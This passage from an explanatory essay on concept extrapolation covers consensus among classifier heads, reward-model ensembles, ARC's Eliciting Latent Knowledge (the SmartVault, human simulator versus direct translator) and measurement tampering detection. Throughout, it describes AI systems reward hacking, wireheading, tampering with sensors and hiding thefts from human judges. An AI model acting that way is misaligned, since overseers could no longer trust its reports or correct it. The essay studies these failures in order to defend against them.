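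The cut-off rules show that the limit can be reached. Suppose the 1,000 readings arrive from lowest to highest, and all of them are healthy. For each new reading, only one remaining cut-off gives "ill", and the answer eliminates only that one. The learner has to ask 1,000 times, although ten well-chosen questions would have been enough.

A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can also learn from few corrections. It predicts what most of the remaining hypotheses predict, so every mistake eliminates at least half of them. With 1,001 cut-offs, it makes at most nine mistakes. The cautious learner loses this advantage because it asks even when only one hypothesis disagrees with the rest, and the answer usually eliminates only that one.

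When N is exponential in the number of features, the number of requests can be too. Suppose 20 features are arranged in ten pairs, and the intended concept is a conjunction that requires one feature from each pair. There are 2^10, or 1,024, such conjunctions, and all of them fit source data in which each example has either all 20 features or none. If each new case has exactly one feature from each pair, only one conjunction is true of it, so each "no" from the person eliminates only that conjunction. The learner may therefore need 1,023 requests to identify the intended concept.

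More generally, n features can require about 2^(n/2) requests, the rate Li and colleagues give for conjunctions. They contrast this with a learner that guesses "no" when uncertain and makes at most n + 1 mistakes.

| Features | Answers if the developer can choose any example | Mistakes if the learner guesses, at most | Requests if it never guesses, worst case at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 31 |
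| 20 | 20 | 21 | 1,023 |
| 40 | 40 | 41 | 1,048,575 |

If the 1,024 conjunctions are equally probable, the learner asks for about 500 human answers on average before the intended one is clear, whatever order the cases come in. This high number depends on every case having one feature from each pair, which would rarely be true of real data.

A developer who can tolerate a few mistakes can avoid most of the requests. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give a method that allows one mistake. If fewer than √N hypotheses disagree with the majority, the learner follows the majority. Otherwise it asks, and either answer eliminates at least √N hypotheses, so it asks at most √N times before its first mistake. That mistake leaves fewer than √N hypotheses, and the learner then asks whenever they disagree. The total is at most 2√N requests. With k mistakes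 allowed, the limit is (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)). A learner that may make log₂ N mistakes never has to ask, because it can always follow the majority. The table shows the limits for 2^20 hypotheses, using N − 1 for a learner that may make no mistakes and the formula for one to three mistakes.

| Mistakes allowed | Requests, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 305 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 20 | 0 |

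Allowing one mistake cuts the limit by a factor of more than 500. This is a good trade for a photo classifier, but not for a system whose first mistake could be irreversible.

Some infinite families need very few requests. Li and colleagues describe an agent that travels through a network where the cost of each link is a weighted sum of three known attributes, but the weights are unknown. An agent that guesses equal weights after its first trip keeps taking the same path, which costs 13, and never discovers one that costs 12. A cautious agent works out which costs follow from those it has already seen. It needs at most three new observations, because three independent ones determine all the weights. The same reasoning would apply to a human value if it were a weighted sum of a few known quantities. For a system with only a list of heads, the general limit is still N − 1.

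### Caution as a substitute for choosing

A developer could leave the choice open and have the system act only when all its heads agree. With yes-or-no labels, this requires less than coverage, because the system makes a mistake only if every head is wrong about the same case. The head that is right can differ from case to case. An expression detector and a caption reader would be a safe pair even if the designers meant "both" or "either", because those rules give the same answer as the heads whenever the heads agree.

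However, agreement becomes rare as the number of heads grows. If ten heads are independent and each gives "yes" half the time, all ten agree in only one case in 512. A system with a head for every Boolean function that fits the source data would never act on a mixed pattern. Even two heads can cause this if the second always gives the opposite answer to the first on mixed patterns, as an ideal second D-BAT head would learn to do.

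The heads can also agree on a wrong answer if none of them has learned the intended concept. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ always match in the source data, the heads have learned x₁ and x₂, and the designers meant x₃. If all eight patterns are equally common in the target data, the heads agree on half of the cases. The system is wrong on half of those, because it is wrong whenever x₃ differs from the value the heads agree on.

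For an agent with candidate reward functions, requiring agreement would often rule out every action. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong suggests a conservative mixture instead, such as taking the logarithm of each candidate reward and maximising the sum. Suppose one candidate rewards videos of happy people and the other rewards real people being happy. The agent spends a share x of its budget on videos and the rest on people, and each unit of budget produces 1,000 times as much of the first reward as of the second. If the agent maximised the plain sum, it would spend everything on videos. The sum of logarithms is

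ln(1000x) + ln(1 − x) = ln 1000 + ln x + ln(1 − x),

which is largest at x = 0.5. The factor of 1,000 only adds a constant, so it has no effect on the split. Logarithms also have diminishing returns, which discourages the agent from giving up one candidate entirely for the sake of another.

The mixture gets worse with more candidates, because if K candidates compete for the same budget in this way, each gets a share of 1/K. With 100 candidates, the intended one gets 1 per cent. If the intended reward is not among the candidates, it gets nothing except by accident. Some candidates do not compete, as in Armstrong's example of a goal of making paperclips, which an agent can easily combine with human flourishing by producing more of both.

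Armstrong accepts that the method doesn't really work for directly opposed values, such as favouring human happiness and favouring extreme suffering. If one candidate rewards a quantity h between 0 and 1 and the other rewards 1 − h, the sum of their logarithms is largest at h = 0.5, which is a poor result under either. He calls conservative combination a placeholder for a fuller method. Even in CoinRun, where the two goals are compatible, the cautious agent, which averaged both candidate rewards, got fewer coins than the one that received a single bit of human feedback.

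### Is it enough to keep the top 100 hypotheses?

Researchers debated a large-scale version of acting by consensus in the comments on Abram Demski's LessWrong post *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). Michael Cohen defends an algorithm that learns to imitate a person. It keeps the most probable hypotheses about what the person would do, perhaps 100, and acts when they agree. When they disagree, it hands control to the person. This guards against a *malign* hypothesis, one that predicts the person well for a long time and then predicts a harmful action. One benign and accurate hypothesis in the top 100 would be enough to block that action, because the two would disagree.

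Demski objects that the benign hypothesis has to stay in the top 100 the whole time. Suppose the algorithm is imitating someone called Sally, and no hypothesis predicts all of her quirks. A benign hypothesis happens to be right about her opinions on flowers, and a malign one about her opinions on butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important in Sally's life, the benign hypothesis loses probability and may drop out. The top 100 could then all be malign and agree on a harmful action.

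Cohen replies that knowledge of butter is no more likely to come with a malign hypothesis than with a benign one. Hypotheses about butter and hypotheses about flowers should each have benign and malign versions, and an intelligent system could combine one about butter with one about flowers. He concedes that a search which considers only a few hypotheses might miss the benign version.

Cohen and Demski also disagree about how much computation this would take. Cohen argues that any search for a good hypothesis considers many others along the way, so the algorithm only has to keep the runners-up. Demski points out that deep learning instead adjusts one network step by step, and the earlier versions are mostly worse and too similar to the final one for their agreement to mean much. A developer would need to train 100 separate networks. Repeated runs of the same procedure might all produce the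 same kind of malign hypothesis, so Demski concludes that the number of networks may have to be extremely large.

Demski also worries that a malign hypothesis could choose when to disagree, and so control when the system asks for help. Cohen thinks this gives it little power, since one request is enough to eliminate a hypothesis that disagrees wrongly.

Cohen says the result reduces the problem to extracting diverse models from a neural network, which he considers unsolved but perhaps tractable. Extracting diverse models is also the unsolved part of concept extrapolation. With consensus, the developer doesn't need to identify the right head but still has to obtain it, and Demski's Sally example shows that this head must also survive later evidence.

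### Ensembles that share their errors

Experiments with language models show how often separately trained networks make the same mistakes. A *reward model* is a network trained on human judgements to score a language model's responses. Developers train the language model to get high scores, or generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Either method can produce bad responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, a problem called *reward hacking*. Combining several reward models should help if they make different mistakes.

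Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this on two summarisation tasks and one dialogue task. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each network five times for every task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on familiar data but often diverged on new responses. On two of the tasks, models from different pretraining runs picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

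Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models resisted reward hacking better than single models, and that ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than those that differed only in fine-tuning. But the members of an ensemble shared some errors. Language models trained against the ensembles wrote summaries that were too short when the goal was factual accuracy and too long when it was general quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Using the lowest of the five scores, which is close to requiring consensus, generally worked worse than the other ways of combining them.

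Using evaluators from different model families has not solved the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems without showing it the correct answers. Its reward was the average judgement of four evaluators: the model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

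Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why adding more judges has limited value. If J judges have equally large errors and the average correlation between those errors is ρ, their mean score is only as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For positive ρ, this number can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors | 5 judges | 100 judges | Limit |
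|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |

Afrin and Shihab also prove that an error all the judges share cannot be detected from their scores alone. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are identical to those accurate judges would give if long answers really were better. Detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality or an extra assumption.

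These ensembles are only indirect evidence about diversified heads, because nobody trained their members to disagree. Heads trained to disagree might share fewer errors, but having the same body and pretraining could cause them to make the same mistakes. The advantage of using different pretraining seeds suggests that this sharing matters.

Asking a person only about examples on which the heads disagree cannot reveal errors that all the heads share. Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples by ensemble disagreement did no better than random choice for training language reward models. A developer should therefore reserve some of the person's answers for a random sample of cases where the heads agree. If the heads are all wrong in 1 per cent of those cases, the person must judge 299 of them correctly to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one error.

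## Does the approach fail for concepts humans cannot judge?

The label counts so far allow for a person who makes occasional random mistakes. They do not allow for one who is wrong about the very cases that separate the heads. With the captioned faces, or the tank photographs that Leask and colleagues used, this was hardly a risk, because anyone can recognise a smile or a tank. A *superhuman concept* is one whose correct application in the deciding cases is beyond what humans can judge. One argument predicts that for such a concept, human answers will select the wrong head, however many heads the developer trains. It has four steps:

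1. A model that knows more than its designers can represent rules that they cannot, so more hypotheses fit their labels.
2. One hypothesis that fits is "what a human would say", and it fits the labels at least as well as the truth does.
3. This hypothesis differs from the truth only where humans are wrong.
4. The developer asks people about the cases on which the heads disagree most. For these two hypotheses, those are the cases where humans are wrong, so the answers favour "what a human would say".

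The first three steps come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The fourth follows from how methods such as DivDis choose their questions.

### The SmartVault and its two reporters

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that operates a high-security building, the SmartVault, to protect a diamond. Part of the system, the *predictor*, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose video looks good to them.

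Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. But to predict that video, the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting the system to report such facts.

The obvious method is to add a second head, the *reporter*, to the predictor's network and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The training examples show a weaker AI operating the vault, so people can tell what happened and label every case correctly. The developers hope the reporter will also answer correctly about plans that people cannot follow.

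Two different reporters do equally well on these examples. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. For example, the predictor might store what is at each point in space, while a person thinks only of whether the diamond is "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks which of these places contains it. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person watching would conclude. The two give the same answers unless a plan is good enough to fool people.

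People produced the labels, so simulating people is in a sense the correct way to reproduce them. If people mislabel even a few training examples, a human simulator fits the data better than a head that reports the truth. Suppose they mislabel 2 per cent of the source data and the developer sets ε, the tolerated error, at 1 per cent. A head that learns the truth then has an error of 2 per cent, so it falls outside the ε-optimal set and training penalises it. Christiano and colleagues set such mistakes aside. They need only the weaker claim that the human simulator and the truthful reporter fit equally well, which leaves it unclear which one training would produce.

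A capable model may also represent human judgement because this helps it predict human behaviour. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* argues, for example, that knowing what looks like a tree to people is more useful for predicting their behaviour than knowing what is actually a tree, and that a large enough reporter would eventually contain a human simulator.

### "Is good" and "looks good to the judge"

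As a small example of diversifying and then asking, suppose a developer has three heads that classify plans, and a plan is good if the diamond stays in the vault. The first head has learned "is good", the second "looks good to the judge", and the third "the alarm stays silent". All three agree on the source data, which contain only ordinary successes and obvious thefts. The target data contain 1,000 plans of four kinds.

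| Kind of plan | Number | Is good | Looks good to the judge | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary success | 450 | yes | yes | yes |
| Obvious theft | 400 | no | no | no |
| Success with a false alarm | 50 | yes | yes | no |
| Concealed theft | 100 | no | yes | yes |

The heads disagree only on the last two kinds of plan. The judge answers "good" both to a success with a false alarm and to a concealed theft. The first answer rightly eliminates the alarm head, but the second eliminates the correct head. The only head left is "looks good to the judge", which classifies 600 plans as good, and one in six of those is a theft.

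Asking about random plans is no safer. If the judge labels all 1,000, the scores are as follows:

| Head | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is good | 100% | 90% |
| Looks good to the judge | 90% | 100% |
| Alarm stays silent | 85% | 95% |

The right head ranks last. With labels on 16 randomly chosen examples, there is a 19 per cent chance that none involves a concealed theft, in which case the right head ties for first place. With 100 labels the chance falls to about one in 38,000, so more labels make the outcome worse.

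Adding judges would not help either if they all missed the same concealed thefts, just as an ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members share.

### Why more heads do not help

With enough labels, the developer selects the head that disagrees with the judge least often on the target data. If the judge is wrong on a share e of that data, the right head disagrees with the judge on that same share, so the developer rejects it if another head disagrees less. In the example, e is 0.1 and the alarm head disagrees with the judge on a share of 0.05, so the developer would choose the alarm head over the right one even if the human simulator were missing.

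Extra heads can therefore turn a success into a failure. With only two heads for the captioned faces, and captions and expressions in conflict on half of the photographs, a judge who misread 10 per cent of the expressions would still choose the expression head, because the caption head would disagree with the judge much more often. Each additional head might match the judge's answers more closely than the expression head does, and be chosen instead.

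This problem is separate from that of covering many hypotheses. It can occur with only two hypotheses, and a developer with a head for every hypothesis and unlimited human answers would still choose the human simulator. Better training objectives or heads that take less compute could therefore solve the coverage problem without solving this one.

### Can the judges catch up?

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels. In one, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer would then contradict the operator's correct label.

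However, a better simulator still fits. It checks for every flaw a person could have thought of, finds flaw 9, and matches the operator's label. It goes wrong only when the AI's attack relies on something no person understands, such as a property of transistors that lets it corrupt the computer's memory.

AI assistants could teach people about transistors, but Christiano and colleagues worry that this could take far more computation than training the predictor. Their reason is that learning to explain something can require more computation than learning to predict it. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might be much easier to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They also consider having people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

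Each time the judges improve, a new wrong hypothesis fits the labels. If better tools exposed 90 of the 100 concealed thefts, "looks good to the old judge" would no longer match the labels, but "looks good to the new judge" would match them all and still approve ten thefts. Exposing the other 90 would be a large practical gain, and may be all a developer needs for a system of limited ability. Christiano and colleagues reject improving the judges as a full solution because they want a method that works however capable the system becomes, and they count any plausible case of failure against a proposal.

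### From one reporter to many

ARC then offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Some entrants suggested something close to diversification, which was to train many reporters on different data, or from different random starting points, and keep those that agreed with the rest. ARC replied in *ELK prize results* that this can help only if the group already contains a direct translator. Even then, if training favours certain human simulators, selecting for agreement will tend to favour them too.

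Another suggestion was to show each reporter a random part of the predictor's internal state, in the hope that some parts would be enough for translation but not for simulating a human. ARC's counterexample is a predictor in which simulation requires much less of the state than translation. Almost every part that allowed translation would then also allow simulation. Entrants also proposed training the reporter on a series of increasingly careful human judges and hoping that it would extrapolate to the truth. But it might instead learn to imitate a judge somewhat better than any in the training data, and that judge could still miss some kinds of tampering.

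*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to the ELK report, comes closest to applying the argument to concept extrapolation by name. It imagines a training method that guarantees a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no" and correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set that people can label. A developer could add that case to the easy set and train again, repeating this until the reporter had answered everything. The write-up takes this as a sign that no such method exists, but does not prove it. In the comments, one of its authors asks how far concept extrapolation can go, and whether examples from a limited setting can extend a concept to "situations that humans don't yet understand". A reader notes that unlimited success would mean solving arbitrary cases of model splintering.

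Another reader offers a simpler argument. Suppose two possible worlds have the same easy cases and the same labels, but different right answers for some new case. No learner can tell which world it is in, so a safe one must answer "no". The author objects that the same reasoning would make it impossible to learn to tell cats from dogs, since the labels always fit some other question too, yet classifiers learn to do this in practice. Here too, the labels fit both the direct translator and the human simulator, so which one training tends to produce depends on inductive bias and is an empirical question.

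### Acting on disagreement without settling it

A developer can avoid the fourth step of the argument by not asking anyone to choose among the heads. In the vault example, a system that acts only when all three heads answer "yes" would approve the 450 ordinary successes and no thefts. It would also reject 50 good plans because of false alarms, but this may matter little if the planner can search for another plan.

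Disagreement between heads works as a warning only if people cannot overrule it after looking at the case. Anyone who watched the video of a concealed theft would conclude that the dissenting head had made a mistake. Disagreement must therefore stop the plan, whatever the human judge thinks.

Consensus also still depends on which hypotheses the heads cover. With only the human simulator and the alarm head, the system would approve 550 plans, including all 100 concealed thefts. ARC thinks a group with even one direct translator is most of what anyone could hope for.

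Reporters can also make the same mistakes, as the reward models did. In the comments on *Implications of automated ontology identification*, the author proposes giving each reporter different sensors, such as a camera or a microphone, so that their errors are independent. A reader replies that no two sets of sensor data are completely unrelated. A planner that searches for plans every head accepts makes this problem worse, because its search may select the cases where all the heads are wrong.

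### Comparing what the heads depend on

The direct translator and the human simulator use different information, so a developer might be able to tell them apart without judging any disputed case. Two situations could have the same predicted video, with the diamond safe in one and the camera hacked in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer to both, while a direct translator can give different answers. This suggests favouring heads whose answers vary when the video stays the same.

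In the *ELK prize results*, ARC points out that a head could pass this test by guessing. It could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and pick any story that fits the video. Its answers would vary between the two situations without tracking what had happened.

A test that ARC considered worth a prize looks for heads whose answers change sharply when the situation changes only slightly. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond in its place. Putting up the screen takes one second on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The camera records the first nine attempts, but the tenth takes about two thousandths of a second and fits between two frames. The direct translator reports a theft every time, while the human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that all is well,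 although the tenth attempt hardly differs from the ninth.

The difficulty is measuring how small a change is. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the text but greatly changes what it describes. An honest translator's answers would then change abruptly too, and a human simulator's could appear smoother.

These counterexamples are all hypothetical. They show that a test could fail, but not how often it would fail on real networks. Two or three imperfect tests could still help a developer who has a few heads to choose from, since the tests do not rely on a judge whom the plan has fooled.

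### Cases that a machine can check

In some subjects, people don't have to judge which answer is right. A proof-checking program can verify every step of a formal proof too long for anyone to follow, so it can distinguish "is valid" from "looks valid to a mathematician" on a proof where the two differ. Running a piece of software, or waiting to see whether a predicted event occurs, can also settle a disagreement.

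If the developer can find even one checked case that people get wrong, that is enough to rule out a human simulator. If the cases are random and people are wrong on 10 per cent of them, checking 29 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. But a checker works only on questions that someone has formalised. A program can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, and people still have to judge whether the statement expresses what they meant.

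Checkable cases might also provide training data for subjects without a checker. Several ELK entrants suggested using simulated worlds, where the developer knows everything that happened. ARC worries that a reporter could learn to translate honestly in simulations but behave differently on real data. Preventing that would require a wide range of extremely realistic simulations, which are very hard to build.

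### ACE on tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues ran the closest experimental test of concept extrapolation on this problem. In *measurement tampering detection*, several sensors measure whether an outcome was good. The sensors are always accurate on the trusted data, but on the untrusted data an agent may have tampered with them to hide a bad outcome. The task is to tell real good outcomes from fake ones when every sensor indicates success, so the two competing concepts are "the outcome was good" and "all the measurements are positive".

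They trained two heads with ACE on labelled trusted data and unlabelled untrusted data. About 10 per cent of the untrusted examples were fakes. They used two existing datasets and scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Dataset | Language model | Best method's AUROC | How ACE compared |
|---|---|---|---|
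| Diamond in a Vault | CodeGen-350M | 0.985 | Within 1 per cent of the best |
| Generated Stories | Pythia-1B | 0.961 | Below the best, well above the two simple baselines |

The best method on both datasets, called probing for evidence of tamper, looks for untrusted examples in which the sensors contradict one another, since these contradictions are traces of failed tampering. ACE does not use them, so it might still work against an agent skilful enough never to leave any. DivDis did worse than ACE, especially on the stories, but beat two simple baselines, a classifier trained on the trusted data alone and one that predicted whether all the sensors would report success. Each result is an average over eight runs.

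This is good evidence that a head can separate an outcome from its measurements without labels for the disputed cases. It is weaker evidence about superhuman concepts, because the scores could be calculated only if the benchmark's designers knew which successes were fake. The models were also small, with 350 million and about a billion parameters, and nothing suggests that they understood the outcomes better than people do. The rival hypothesis, "all the measurements are positive", is also much simpler than a simulation of a human judge.

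Daniels and colleagues could also choose between heads easily because they knew that the agent in these datasets never tampers when the outcome is really good. So whenever the two concepts differ, the right answer is "no". They built this into the training by asking for only one kind of disagreement. They also assumed a minimum mix rate of 0.1, which was close to the true rate.

Knowledge of that kind might be available for some superhuman concepts. If deception only ever makes bad plans look good, a developer can choose "is good" over "looks good to the judge" by preferring the head that approves fewer plans, without understanding any of the concealed thefts. This rule is less helpful when there are more heads. It doesn't determine whether to prefer "is good" or "the alarm stays silent", because each approves some plans that the other rejects, and it would favor a head that rejected every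 plan over all the others.

### Strong models and weaker teachers

Daniels and colleagues hope to apply ACE to two related problems next. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, and researchers hope it will become more accurate than the supervisor. In *easy-to-hard generalisation*, a model learns from easy examples with reliable labels and has to answer hard ones. Training a SmartVault reporter on the weak AI's plans is an example of easy-to-hard generalisation. The tampering experiment is partly an example too, since its untrusted examples are consistently harder. Daniels and colleagues warn that this difference in difficulty could make heads disagree even where the two concepts agree.

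Experiments of this sort can detect a pure simulator. If the supervisor is right 90 per cent of the time, a student that copies it perfectly also scores 90 per cent. A student that scores 95 per cent must have corrected at least half of the supervisor's mistakes, so it has learned something other than what the supervisor would say. A score of 90 per cent would be harder to interpret, because the student might have corrected some mistakes and made new ones.

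The scoring again requires someone to know the right answers. A researcher can withhold those answers from training to imitate the position of a person supervising a superhuman system. The result shows which hypothesis training favours on questions people can settle. Applying it to questions they cannot settle assumes that the same bias continues there. It might not, because a model's picture of the world could become less like a human's as the model grows more capable. Direct translation would then become more complicated, while simulating a person would stay about as hard as before.

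### When human judgement is the standard

The argument requires a right answer that doesn't depend on what people think. The diamond has one, but it is less clear that values do. When the old concept of death splintered, for example, nobody could have shown that people's new definition was factually wrong. If the intended concept is whatever well-informed people would choose, an accurate simulation of those people is the right head. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong denies that human values have a "true essence" to be discovered.

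Armstrong still accepts a version of the argument's second step. In the example of the happy videos, the best-fitting hypothesis is a case of *wireheading*, in which a system secures the reward signal itself. Armstrong thinks developers can rule this out fairly easily, perhaps with a formal definition of wireheading, though this too is unproven. Armstrong also says human feedback is reliable exactly when it points towards people's real values. A developer who does not yet know those values cannot use this test to decide which answers to trust.

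Armstrong returned to the subject in August 2026 under the name *value generalisation*, meaning the ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither the AI nor people have met. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) proposes a small research team to work on it. Armstrong argues that most ways alignment can fail are failures of value generalisation, and that nobody can divide alignment into simpler problems without solving this one. Armstrong also distinguishes an AI that knows which course humans would consider best from one that follows it, and argues that the knowledge is useless unless developers can build it into the system's goals.

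A direct translator would not be enough for that purpose, since a system could carry out concealed thefts and still report every one truthfully. "What humans would consider best" can mean what they would think after watching the doctored video, or what they would think after learning everything the system knows. The human simulator uses the first meaning. The second is much closer to the intended concept, but human labels do not separate the two when the labelers don't know what the system knows.

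*Implications of automated ontology identification* gives an example in which even a careful investigation would not help. A robotic surgeon could turn a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's body would be healthy, but it would starve because it could not digest any food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would call the operation a success, and an autopsy a few days later would find nothing wrong with the organs. Mirroring a diamond would not matter to anyone. A system needs facts about chemistry to know that mirroring is harmless for diamonds and fatal for dogs, but it also needs to know what people value in a dog to know that it should stop and mention this. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* states that conclusion in its title, contrary to the hope in the ELK report that a system could learn value-neutral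 concepts first and leave the values to people.
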